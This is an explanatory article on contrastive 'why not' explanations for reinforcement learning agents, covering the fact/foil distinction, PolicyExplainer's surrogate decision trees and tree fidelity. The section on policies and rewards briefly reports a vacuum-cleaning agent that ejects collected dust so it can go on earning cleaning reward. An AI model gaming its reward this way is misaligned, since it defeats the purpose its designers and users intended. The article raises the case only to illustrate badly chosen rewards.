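# Answering why an agent did not choose another action by comparing rules for nearby states

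## What a why-not question about an agent asks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Researchers have trained agents to play games, drive cars, control robots and plan medical treatment. People who work with an agent often want to know why it did one thing when they expected another. They might ask why a car braked instead of changing lanes, or why a patient was given one drug instead of the usual one. These are why-not questions. One way to answer them is to find a very similar situation in which the agent would have taken the expected action, and then compare the rules that cover the two situations. If the rules differ only in how long the gap in the next lane must be, the car didn't change lanes because the gap was too short.

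Philosophers and psychologists have found that people use "why not" to ask more than one question, so whether that answer is good depends on which one the person was asking.

### The terms, with a robot vacuum cleaner

A robot vacuum cleaner is an *agent*, meaning that it observes its surroundings and picks actions that change them. The *state* is the situation it faces at one moment, described by a list of numbers that each give the value of one *feature*. Suppose this robot's features are its battery level, its distance from the charging dock and how full its dust bin is. At a quarter past ten, its state is 26%, 6 metres, 40%. It can carry on cleaning, drive back to the dock, or stop and beep for its owner.

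The agent's *policy* maps each state to the action the agent takes there. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π: S → A, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The agent learns its policy from *rewards*, numbers that it receives after its actions. Developers choose the rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of them. This robot might get one point for every square metre it cleans and lose fifty if its battery dies away from the dock. As an example of badly chosen rewards, Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning, and an owner who saw that would have good reason to ask why.

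An action may pay off late, so the agent has to take account of more than the next reward. The sum that counts is the *return*,

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards weigh. With γ at 0.9, a point on the next step counts in full, a point on the step after that counts 0.9, and the one after that 0.81. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return to expect if the agent takes that action there and follows its policy from then on. In the quarter-past-ten state, driving back might have a Q-value of 34 and carrying on cleaning a Q-value of −12, because the robot would probably run flat in the hall. Many agents simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Others choose partly at random: Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a policy as a set of probabilities over the actions, which allows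 an agent to act differently on two visits to the same state.

A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on features, with an action at the end of every branch. Each path from the first test to an action is a *rule*. If the robot's policy were small enough to write out as a tree, the tree might have two tests (whether the battery is below 30% and whether the dock is within 10 metres) and three rules.

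| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Battery at 30% or more | Carry on cleaning |
| B | Battery below 30%, dock within 10 metres | Drive back to the dock |
| C | Battery below 30%, dock farther than 10 metres | Stop and beep |

The dust bin is part of the state, but it appears in none of the rules. At a quarter past ten, rule B applied. Most real policies are neural networks, which have no rules to read, so researchers train a tree to imitate the network. For the rest of this section, the tree is the policy itself.

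### Fact and foil

When the owner asks "Why did it go back to the dock?", the question leaves out what the owner had expected to see. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they do not mention the other. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the one the questioner had in mind the *foil*. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too.

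The same holds for the robot. If the owner expected it to carry on cleaning, the explanation is the low battery. If the owner expected it to stop and beep, the explanation is that the dock was 6 metres away and not 12. The low battery doesn't explain why it didn't beep, because the robot beeps only when its battery is low. So the same action in the same state needs two unrelated explanations, depending on the foil.

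Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine to show that which cause explains an event depends on what the event is compared with. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India has a famine when other countries hit by the same drought do not. The explanation for that would be another cause of the famine, the government's failure to build up food reserves.

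Lipton's 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the causal view of explanation, on which to explain an event is to give its cause. Its account of which cause is the right one for a given foil has become the usual one, and is known as the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q" (quoted in Miller 2021, *Contrastive explanation*). Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that burns down while the buildings around it do not. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but the other buildings had oxygen too. The explanation is the lit cigarette that someone threw into the hay, because nothing corresponding happened at the other buildings.

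The Difference Condition handles cases that two rival accounts get wrong. On the first, which Lipton calls the exclusion model, we explain P in the ordinary way and then observe that P left no room for Q. Any explanation of P would then work equally well against every foil that P rules out, and the robot example shows that this is false. The philosopher David Lewis proposed instead that we cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's requirement but would no longer explain why he chose Monash. The Difference Condition correctly rejects that explanation, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to the Monash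 one.

Asking why one thing happened rather than another is useful in practice. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke, and an owner who receives a complete scientific explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes it lists also make the car run, so removing one might stop the engine from working. An explanation of why the car smokes *rather than running normally* identifies what to repair. It also requires less knowledge, because it doesn't have to include the causes that the two cases share.

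The psychologist Denis Hilton reached a similar position by treating explanation as a kind of conversation. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, quote his remark that every why-question "has an implicit rather than built into it". If explanation is a kind of conversation, it falls under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the other person needs and no more. The explainer can use the foil to judge how much information is enough. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture as a crow and not a magpie already knows that it shows a bird, so, as Miller observes, an answer about beak and feathers is useless to them.

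Miller's review describes a series of user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not" was among the common questions people asked about context-aware applications, software that reacts to what is happening around its user. In an experiment that Lim and Dey ran with Avrahami, answers to "why" and "why not" improved people's understanding and trust more than answers to "what if" or "how to". Miller also notes that MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, let its users ask "Why didn't you do X?" People tend to ask such questions when something has surprised them, so the foil they name shows what they expected and which part of the system they misunderstood.

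### Is every explanation contrastive?

Miller's review comes close to saying that people only want contrastive explanations. It also reports an objection from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions ask about a plain fact, with no hidden foil. Someone who is curious how a thing came about wants the whole chain of causes that led to it, and a comparison with something that did not happen gives them only part of it. In their view, contrastive questions typically come from surprise, which is only one reason for asking.

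Defenders of the general thesis gain little by answering that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than not-P?". According to Miller, Lipton showed that answering the longer question would require giving all the causes of P, so the foil would no longer narrow the answer. Van Bouwel and Weber seem to be right that some questions are not contrastive in any useful sense, but a method for answering why-not questions doesn't need the general thesis. When the owner asks "Why didn't it carry on cleaning?", the foil is in the question. The objection matters when the owner asks only "Why did it go back?", since the system must then ask for the foil or guess it. Miller accepts that getting a foil from the user may be difficult or even infeasible. An owner who wants the whole story of how the robot came to be where it was should get a different kind of answer.

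Temple objected on logical grounds that "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a combined fact. Lipton answered that explaining the combined fact would require full explanations of both P and not-Q, and people who ask the contrastive question want neither. Miller supports Lipton's answer with the example of a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their features. In its table of features, a bee has four wings and a fly has two. Someone who knows only that the creature in the picture has four wings cannot explain why the program labelled it a bee, because the label also depends on legs, eyes and a stinger. They can, however, explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly. Similarly, the robot went back to the dock because its battery was low and the dock was near, but an owner who asks why it did not carry on cleaning needs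 to hear only about the battery.

### One situation or two

The Difference Condition needs two histories to compare, but the robot has only one. At a quarter past ten it was in one state and drove back to the dock, and there was no second case in which it carried on cleaning. Lipton admits that the account runs smoothly only where there are two actual cases. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, the rise in temperature obviously made the difference, yet there is no second thermometer to compare.

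Miller's structural-model paper separates two kinds of question, following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. A *counterfactual question*, "Why P rather than Q?", concerns one situation in which P happened and Q did not. A *bi-factual question*, "Why P here but Q there?", concerns two situations, and both P and Q happened. Miller calls the second event a *surrogate* because it stands in for the foil. Doctors in an intensive care unit wanted a bi-factual answer when they asked an AI diagnosis tool for past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. An owner also wants a bi-factual answer when asking why the robot went back this morning but kept cleaning at the same hour yesterday.

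The two questions get separate definitions, both built on the structural causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Factors outside such a model set some of its variables (the outside variables), and equations set the rest. A *situation* is a model together with one setting of the outside variables. For the robot, the outside variables would determine the battery, the distance and the bin, and one equation, the policy, would turn these into an action. Roughly, a set of variable values is a cause of an event if it meets three conditions. First, the values and the event are both actual. Second, giving those variables some other values, while keeping certain others as they were, would have prevented the event. Third, no smaller set of values meets the first two conditions.

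A contrastive cause is then a pair: the same variables with two different sets of values. For the counterfactual question, Miller requires the following.

- The first set of values is at least part of a cause of the fact in the actual situation.
- The foil is false in that situation.
- Under some hypothetical change to the model's variables, the second set of values would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
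- The two sets have no value in common.
- The pair is as large as it can be without breaking any of these requirements.

The fourth requirement is a formal version of Lipton's Difference Condition. In Miller's table, the bee and the fly both have six legs and five eyes, so the comparison leaves them out. It includes the bee's stinger and four wings, because a fly would have had no stinger and two wings.

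The definition for the bi-factual question is shorter because it involves no hypothetical change. The second set of values only has to be part of a cause of the surrogate in the situation where the surrogate occurred. In the bee-and-fly example, both definitions give the same features.

Comparing nearby states relies on replacing a counterfactual question with a bi-factual one. The owner asks the counterfactual question of why the robot drove back at a quarter past ten rather than cleaning. The system looks for a close state in which the policy gives the foil, cleaning, and finds the *foil state* (30%, 6 metres, 40%). Rule A covers the foil state and rule B covers the actual state. The system reports the difference between the rules, which is that the battery was below 30%. Strictly, this answers the bi-factual question of why the robot drives back in the actual state but cleans in the foil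 state.

The robot may never have been in the foil state, so "there" is not quite a second event of the kind Miller has in mind. Still, anyone can check what the policy does in that state by running it on the three numbers. No such check is possible in Lipton's example of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis. Lipton suggests that our real interest is in Smith alone. We would like to compare Smith with the same Smith in a nearby world where he stays healthy. Nobody can observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead. With a policy, we can make the direct comparison by taking the quarter-past-ten state and changing only the battery level.

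The most important condition for a fair exchange is that the differences the system reports are what switch the action. Suppose its search had instead returned a state with the battery at 70%, the distance at 2 metres and the bin at 5%. That state differs from the actual one in all three features, and a system that listed all three would mislead the owner. Comparing the rules eliminates two of them, because the bin appears in neither rule and both states meet rule B's condition on distance. A direct test is to put the reported value into the actual state, keep everything else the same, and run the policy again. The robot cleans when the battery is set to 70%, but when only the distance is changed to 2 metres and the battery stays at 26%, it drives back as before, so the distance doesn't belong in the answer. Sometimes the foil appears only when two features change together, and then the answer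 has to mention both.

The policy must also be the same on both sides of the comparison. Miller's definition of a bi-factual question allows for two different models, such as a program before and after an update. If the robot received new software overnight, the difference between its behavior yesterday and today may have nothing to do with its battery. There must also be some state in which the agent takes the foil action. A robot without a mop has no state in which it mops, so its owner has nothing to compare. Miller holds that the proper reply to a question about an impossible foil is that the foil is impossible.

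Comparing nearby states also fails when an agent chooses partly at random. If the robot sometimes drives back and sometimes cleans in the same state, the nearest state in which it cleans is the one it is already in, so there is no difference to report. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that plays the same song in answer to a tenth of all requests. The song is a fine choice each time, so only the pattern needs explaining, and comparing two states does not explain it.

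Miller complains that most systems that accept why-not questions make no explicit use of the difference between the fact and the foil. Comparing the rules addresses this complaint, at least in design. A system that printed rules A and B in full would be open to the same complaint, because the owner would have to find the difference.

### Two readings of "why not?"

Even when the foil is specified, "Why didn't it carry on cleaning?" can mean two things. The owner may want to know what would have had to be different for the robot to carry on, which could be answered with "The battery would have had to be at 30% or more." Or the owner may want to know what would have happened if it had carried on, and then the answer could be "It would have run flat in the hall."

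The difference is the direction in time. Lipton uses the term forward counterfactual for a statement about how things would have been later if something earlier had been different. These are often easy to judge. For example, if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. A backward counterfactual goes from a changed outcome to what must have come before it, and tends to be much vaguer. If the match had not lit, it is unclear whether somebody would still have struck it. The first reading of the owner's question is backward. Many states lead to cleaning, including one where the battery is full and the robot is beside its dock, and the question doesn't specify which state is meant.

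Lipton thinks contrasts exist partly to reduce this vagueness. Naming a foil narrows down which other outcome we should imagine, and choosing a similar case for comparison holds fixed whatever the two cases share. The search for the *nearest* foil state supplies that similar case. Without it, the first reading has no definite answer, so the answer depends on how the system measures nearness.

Each reading has its own literature, but both are called counterfactual explanation, which causes much confusion. Gajcin and Dusparic use the first reading and define a counterfactual explanation as one that shows how the input to a system could change so that the system makes a different decision. Their example is a person refused a loan who wants to know what to change in the application. Merhout and Inclezan use the second reading. To explain why a vehicle took road A, they suppose that it did not,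 find that the journey would have taken longer, and conclude that it took road A to save time.

Suppose that 26% of charge would in fact have been enough to finish the room and get back to the dock, so the robot's threshold is too cautious. The answer to the first reading is still that the battery was below 30%, and that at 30% the robot would have carried on. Only the answer to the second reading, that the robot would have finished the job with charge to spare, shows the owner that the policy is a poor one. But an answer to the second reading, such as "it would have run flat", doesn't give the battery level at which the robot would have kept going, which the owner needs to know to get a clean floor next time.

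Miller's review distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision was good without trying to describe how the system reached it. Answers to the second reading of the question are closer to justifications. The distinction is less clear for agents that choose by Q-value, because their choices depend on expected consequences.

Comparing rules for nearby states answers the first reading of the question. PolicyExplainer, a system that Mishra, Soni, Huang and Bryan introduced in 2021, answers a user's "why not?" this way. But the user may well have meant the second reading, and the wording of the question usually doesn't show which one they meant.

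## The procedure from question to answer

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a tool for people who have to deal with an agent's decisions but know little about reinforcement learning. A user picks a state on the screen and can ask why the agent takes its action there, or why it doesn't take some other action. The user can also ask when, in general, the agent takes a given action. To answer, PolicyExplainer lists states with the action the agent takes in each, trains a decision tree to reproduce the list, and takes its answers from the tree, without looking inside the agent. A revised version of the paper, presented at a visualization conference in 2022, describes the same procedure.

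### What the method needs

To answer a why-not question, the method needs a list of states and the action the agent takes in each. How the agent chooses its actions does not matter. Mishra and colleagues tried the system on three tasks, each with a different kind of agent.

| Task | States in the list | Features | Actions | How the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 500 | 4 | 6 | Estimated what each action leads to, then computed a policy |
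| StackBot | 10,368 | 5 | 6 | Learned Q-values as a weighted sum of features |
| HIV treatment | 568 | 6 | 4 | Learned Q-values with a neural network |

PolicyExplainer also extracts the Q-values and rewards for every action in every state and displays them beside the states, but the why-not procedure does not use them.

The features have to be readable because the rules are written entirely in terms of them. Mishra and colleagues assume that an expert in the subject would understand each feature, and they chose tasks whose features already met this requirement. A doctor, for example, knows what a count of infected cells is. But an agent that plays a video game from the screen has pixels for features, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel wouldn't help a person understand the agent's choice. They left such games out because finding readable features that capture what happens in them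 is an unsolved problem. In the 2021 version of the paper, they planned to relax the requirement by adding a translation from states to features that a person could inspect and correct.

### From a list of states to a rule

For example, a delivery robot's state has two features, its battery level in percent and its distance from the charger in kilometres. The robot recharges if its battery is under 35% or the charger is at least 3 km away, and otherwise it delivers. Its operator doesn't know this policy and sees only what the robot does. With its battery at 40% and the charger 1 km away, the robot sets off to deliver a parcel. The operator asks why it didn't recharge, which makes delivering the fact and recharging the foil.

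PolicyExplainer would already have its list of states and actions for this robot, with entries such as "40%, 1 km: deliver". Each entry is a training example (x, y), where x is the state's feature values and y is the action. A standard learning algorithm builds a tree that sorts the examples by action. Each test compares one feature f with a threshold θ, sending states with f < θ left and the rest right. Researchers call this a *surrogate tree* because it stands in for the policy.

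Developers normally keep some examples back to check that a tree also works on cases it wasn't trained on. Mishra and colleagues don't, and they let the tree overfit, or fit its training examples as closely as it can. They argue that this is harmless when the list contains every state, as it does for Taxi and StackBot. The tree then only has to reproduce the list, and theirs picked the agent's action in at least 99% of the listed states.

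The delivery robot's tree tests the battery first. If the battery is under 35%, the tree returns "recharge". If not, it then tests whether the charger is less than 3 km away. The tree therefore contains three rules.

| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery under 35% | Recharge |
| 2 | Battery 35% or more, charger less than 3 km away | Deliver |
| 3 | Battery 35% or more, charger 3 km away or more | Recharge |

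Rule 3 includes a condition on the battery, although the policy sends the robot to a distant charger regardless of its battery level. The condition is there because the tree tests the battery first. A tree that tested the distance first would choose the same actions with different rules.

Each state follows exactly one path through the tree. In the actual state, 40% is not under 35%, so the path goes right, and 1 km is less than 3 km, so it then goes left and ends at "deliver". To turn the path into a rule, PolicyExplainer keeps a range of values for each feature and narrows it at every split:

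- At the start, each feature has its full range. Suppose that is 0 to 100% for the battery and 0 to 10 km for the charger.
- Where the path goes right, the feature tested there keeps only the values at or above the threshold. After the first test, the battery's range is 35 to 100%.
- Where the path goes left, the feature keeps only the values below the threshold. After the second test, the charger's range is 0 to 3 km, with 3 itself excluded.
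- At the end of the path, the rule consists of the ranges of the features that the path tested. It omits all the others.

The result is rule 2. A step to the right replaces the tested feature's range R with R ∩ [θ, ∞), and a step to the left replaces it with R ∩ (−∞, θ). The paper's pseudocode also includes θ in the left-hand range, which doesn't match the tree's test. Read literally, it would put a robot with exactly 35% charge under two rules.

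The narrowing matters more in a deep tree, where one path may test the same feature several times. If a later test checked whether the battery was under 80%, and it was, the range would shrink to between 35% and 80%, and the rule would still have a single condition on the battery. Similarly, a path with nine tests on three features gives a rule with three conditions.

### From the foil to a second rule

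So far the operator's foil has played no part. PolicyExplainer now looks through the list for states in which the agent takes the foil action, and picks the one closest to the actual state. It measures closeness by *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two states' feature values:

d(s, s′) = √[(f₁ − f₁′)² + (f₂ − f₂′)² + … + (fₙ − fₙ′)²]

Suppose the robot recharges in just two of the listed states.

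| Listed state | Battery | Charger | Distance from the actual state (40%, 1 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 km | √(10² + 0²) = 10 |
| B | 40% | 4 km | √(0² + 3²) = 3 |

State B is closer, so it becomes the foil state. Its path through the tree goes right at the battery test and right again at the distance test, which gives rule 3. PolicyExplainer shows the operator rules 2 and 3. Both require a battery of 35% or more and differ only in the distance to the charger, so the operator can conclude that the robot didn't recharge because the charger was less than 3 km away.

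The conclusion is correct, because the robot would recharge if the operator moved the charger 4 km away and changed nothing else. But it would also recharge if the battery fell to 30% and the charger stayed where it was. If state A had been closer, the operator would have seen rule 1 beside rule 2 and concluded, just as correctly, that the battery was the reason. The operator's answer depends only on the distance calculation, which treats a kilometre and a percentage point as equal. If the charger's distance were in metres, B would be 3,000 away and A would be closer.

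PolicyExplainer leaves the last step, comparing the two rules, to the user, but draws both rules in one flowchart to help. Each feature has a dotted line, and each action has a coloured band that runs through the features in its rule, with the required values printed beside them. The bands run together where the rules agree and fork where they differ. In one of the paper's examples from HIV treatment, the user asks why the agent gives no drugs instead of a protease inhibitor alone, and the two rules share one feature before they split.

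Mishra and colleagues acknowledge an earlier system, published by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah in 2017, that answered contrastive questions about robots by comparing similar states in which the robot took each of the two actions. That system gave its answers as text, and PolicyExplainer's main novelty here is that it draws them.

### How the answers to "why" and "when" differ

PolicyExplainer answers a plain "why" question without a search, by tracing the path of the actual state and showing its rule. An operator who asked why the delivery robot delivered would see all of rule 2, including its conditions on the battery and the charger, but no indication of which condition matters more.

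The features that such an answer leaves out can still be informative. In the Taxi task, a taxi moves around a grid of 25 cells, some with walls between them, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and drives to a destination. It loses a point for every step and gains 20 for finishing. In the paper's state 31, the passenger and the destination are both below the taxi, and the taxi moves south. Its rule mentions the positions of the taxi and the passenger, but not the destination. This fits the taxi's behaviour in the neighbouring states 28, 29 and 30, where only the destination is different and the taxi also moves south. The destination doesn't matter until the taxi has picked up the passenger.

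To answer a "when" question, which names an action but no particular state, PolicyExplainer finds every path that ends in that action, counts how many listed states follow each one, and shows the rules for the three paths with the most states. If the operator asked when the delivery robot recharges, PolicyExplainer would find only two paths and show both rules, 1 and 3. The operator would then learn the 35% threshold for recharging, which the why-not answer had left out. In a larger tree, dozens of paths may lead to the same action, and the top three could cover a minority of the cases.

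Mishra and colleagues intend the "when" answer to show the most frequent cases in which the agent takes an action. However, the method counts states rather than visits, so a state the agent enters every day and a state it never enters each count once.

### The robot that carried one box at a time

Mishra and colleagues illustrate the use of why-not answers with a scripted case about an invented user, Gary. A robot called StackBot has to bring two boxes to a goal on a four-by-four grid. Its features are its row and column, the position of each box and its remaining capacity. It loses a point for every step, gains 20 for picking up a box and 350 for delivering one, and gets a further 500 when both are at the goal. The robot has room for two boxes, but Gary doesn't know that the team trained it to be cautious and carry only one at a time.

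Gary first follows the robot's route from state 268 to the end of the task. The robot reaches the second box with room to take it, but carries on to the goal with only the box it already has. Gary traces this decision to state 4950, where the robot moves east instead of picking up the box as he expected. The Q-values for that state show that picking up the box would bring slightly less reward than moving east. This confirms that the robot's choice isn't an accident, but the choice makes no sense to Gary.

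He then asks why the robot moved east instead of picking up the box. PolicyExplainer finds the nearest state in which the robot does pick up a box, and shows two rules:

- The robot moves east when one of the boxes is to the left of the goal and its remaining capacity is 1, which means that it is already holding a box.
- It picks up a box when it is in the same place as the box and its remaining capacity is 2, which means that it is holding nothing.

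Gary notices the difference in capacity. He can't tell from one pair of rules whether the same holds everywhere on the grid, so he asks when the robot picks up boxes. He learns that it does so only when its remaining capacity equals its maximum. Gary now understands that the robot left the second box behind because it never holds two.

The case suits the method well because a single feature, the robot's remaining capacity, explains the whole surprising habit, and that feature is in the list. If the designers had left it out of the state description, neither rule could have mentioned it, and Gary would have had to work out from the boxes' positions that the robot was holding one. Gary needed two questions to understand the habit. The why-not answer gave him a guess, and the "when" answer turned the guess into a general statement. The word "only" in that statement is justified if the three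 paths behind the answer cover every state in which the robot picks up a box.

Gary can't tell from the rules whether the caution is a good idea. None of the listed rewards penalises carrying two boxes, and a second trip takes extra steps, so the caution looks wasteful.

### HIV treatment and the 568 states

The third task is closer to a real decision, and it shows what happens when nobody can list all the states. It comes from a mathematical model of infection. Adams, Banks and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV*, wrote six equations for six quantities in a patient's body:

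- healthy and infected CD4+ T-cells, a type of immune cell that the virus attacks,
- healthy and infected macrophages, another type of immune cell,
- free virus particles,
- the immune cells that kill infected cells.

PolicyExplainer uses these six quantities as the features of a state.

The model includes two types of drug. Reverse transcriptase inhibitors stop the virus from converting its RNA into DNA, which it must do before it can take over a cell. Protease inhibitors act later and disrupt the assembly of new virus particles. Taking both for years may cause serious side effects, and the virus can become resistant. Adams and colleagues therefore looked for schedules that switch the drugs on and off, hoping the immune system would learn to control the virus by itself. Without treatment, an infected patient in their model settles into one of two stable conditions. The bad one has 63,919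 copies of the virus per millilitre and 24 killer immune cells, while the good one has 415 copies and 353,108 killer cells.

*Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006) treats the search for a schedule as a reinforcement learning task. Every five days the agent observes the six quantities and chooses both drugs, either one alone, or neither. Its reward falls with virus particles and drug use and rises with killer cells. After learning from 300 simulated patients, the agent found a schedule that moved a patient from the bad condition towards the good one. PolicyExplainer's agent has the same four options, and a user might ask why it recommends no drugs for a patient who would normally get them.

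Counts of cells and viruses can take any value in this model, so the states cannot all be listed. The counts also differ enormously in size, and in a distance that adds up raw differences, the larger counts can outweigh the smaller ones. Mishra and colleagues cite a public simulator of the model, WhyNot's *HIV*, whose default patient has a million healthy T-cells per millilitre and a single copy of the virus. In the 2021 version, Mishra and colleagues say they reduced the continuous space to the 568 most important states that the agent had encountered.

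For the measure of importance, they refer to Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who needed a way to choose scenes for a short summary of an agent's behavior. A state is important if a wrong action there would be costly:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the Q-value of its best action minus that of its worst. In Amir and Amir's example, a driver's choice between two turns in a city is unimportant if both lead to a similar arrival time. A motorway exit matters more, because missing it may cause a long delay.

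The measure makes sense for choosing what to show people, but it is a questionable way to build a list for why-not questions. If the delivery robot's policy is sensible, it switches from delivering to recharging at a battery level of about 35% because the two actions have become about equally good. The gap between the best and the worst action is then close to zero, so a list of important states would leave out the states around the switch. But a list for why-not questions should include them, because the nearest state with the other action is just across the switch. The effect is probably weaker in the HIV task, where two treatments can be equally good while a third is much worse. Even so, the foil state can only be one of the 568 on the list, and there may be a more similar patient, not on the list, for whom the agent would choose the other treatment.

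Mishra and colleagues name scale as a main limitation of their system, since some video games have millions of states. They suggest grouping similar states or extracting the important ones. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) later made a similar selection in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, where they tested a software library for explaining agents. They used the gap between the best and worst action to pick 100 of 306 states, but they did this to choose which decisions to explain, not to limit where the foil state could come from.

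The program in *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the policy itself instead of using the list or the tree. It starts from the actual state and changes one feature by one step at a time until the action changes. In a Taxi state where the taxi picks up its passenger, moving either the taxi or the passenger to a neighbouring position was enough to change the action. The program works only where features change in discrete steps, so someone would still have to divide the HIV patient's cell counts into steps first.

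## Getting rules that match the agent's behaviour

The rules in a why-not answer come from the surrogate tree, so they describe the agent only where the tree and the agent choose the same action. Researchers call this agreement *fidelity*. *ReShap* (2026), a method for turning trained policies into readable ones, defines it as the percentage of states in which the two policies pick the same action:

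F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[T(s) = π(s)]

S is the set of test states, T(s) is the tree's action in state s, and π(s) is the agent's. The bracket is 1 if the actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

The result depends on which states go into S. Mishra and colleagues count every listed state once. Many other researchers let the agent run and count the states it visits, which gives common states more weight. But a why-not answer may need a foil state that the agent rarely visits, and a tree can score well on visited states and still be wrong about that one.

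A larger tree can usually match the agent more closely, but its rules tend to be longer or to apply to fewer states. Developers therefore have to choose between a large tree that memorises the policy and a small one that people can read.

### Memorising the policy

Mishra and colleagues let their trees memorise, arguing that the list contains every state. That is true for Taxi and StackBot, but a fidelity of 99% still leaves errors in about 100 of StackBot's 10,368 states. A user who asked about one of those states would see a rule for an action the robot doesn't take. Letting the tree grow further should remove these errors, because a tree can always reach 100% if no two states share all their feature values and the agent always does the same thing in the same state.

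The argument fails for the HIV task, where the list contains 568 of infinitely many states. Mishra and colleagues measured fidelity on the states they had used for training, so the figure doesn't measure fidelity for other patients.

A tree can match every state in the list and still get the agent's rule wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's list contains no states with a battery level between 20% and 40%. The robot recharges at 20% and delivers at 40% with the charger nearby. Tree-learning programs commonly put the threshold halfway between two such examples, so this tree would test whether the battery is under 30%. It would reproduce the whole list, for a fidelity of 100%, but the robot's real threshold is 35%. The tree would be wrong about a robot with 32% charge next to its charger, and an operator who asked about the battery would be given the wrong threshold.

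Even with a complete list, memorising makes the rules harder to use. In the extreme case, a tree with a separate leaf for each of StackBot's states would have perfect fidelity, but each rule would only repeat the feature values of one state. A Taxi rule never has more than four conditions, one per feature, however deep the tree is, but the ranges in those conditions can become so narrow that the rule covers only a tiny part of the state space. PolicyExplainer lets the user see this by showing a pie chart of how many states the rule covers.

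A memorising tree has to reproduce even the agent's arbitrary choices. If StackBot has to go two cells east and two cells south, any order of moves is equally good, and its choice between them is arbitrary. A user who asks why the robot went east instead of south may then get a narrow rule that looks like a reason.

### Limiting the tree

By contrast, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, limited the tree to as many leaves as the agent had actions, because they thought an unrestricted tree would overwhelm people with conditions. For comparison, they grew other trees until every leaf held examples of only one action. They then ran the trained agents for 100 episodes and measured how often each tree predicted the agent's action.

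| Task | Features | Actions | Limited tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 | 2 | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car out of a valley) | 3 | 3 | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 4 | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker (walk on two legs) | 14 | 4 | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft (a simplified strategy game) | 9 | 4 | 97.4% | 86.0% |

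The limited CartPole tree has only one test and two leaves, yet it predicted the agent's action correctly about 97% of the time. The limited BipedalWalker tree was correct 68% of the time, so about one answer in three would have given a rule for an action the agent hadn't taken.

Removing the limit helped little. The largest gain, on Taxi, was less than four points, and the unlimited trees did worse on MountainCar and StarCraft. Madumal and colleagues conclude that a limited tree is accurate enough for explanation. However, their comparison probably understates how accurate a large tree can be, because they collected the training examples while the agents were still learning. A tree that fits those examples closely also reproduces early mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Mishra and colleagues trained on the finished Taxi policy in every state and reached 99%.

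Limiting the tree to one leaf per action also causes a problem for why-not questions. The delivery robot has two actions, so its tree would have a single test. If that test were on the battery, state B (40% charge, charger 4 km away) would fall under the same rule as the actual state (40%, 1 km), even though the robot recharges in one and delivers in the other. The system would then have no difference between rules to show. The robot has two reasons to recharge, so its tree needs three leaves.

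### Fidelity in newer work

Much higher fidelity is possible for complicated agents, but the trees can become very large. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate drones that coordinate by sending each other messages. The trees matched the drones' actions in 97.9% of 20,000 states kept out of training. But a tree 15 tests deep had about 1,800 leaves, and one 20 tests deep had about 4,200. A person could read a single rule from a tree that large but not the whole tree, though a program can process all of it, and Farooq and Iqbal wanted a program to check the trees for safety.

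Better features made the trees match the agent's behaviour much more closely. With the drones' 14 raw measurements, such as position and velocity, the trees reached only 78.2%. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 features, including the distance to the nearest target, and gained almost 20 percentage points. Each test in an ordinary tree uses one feature, so a policy that depends on the distance between two points may need many tests on coordinates, but only one test if distance is a feature.

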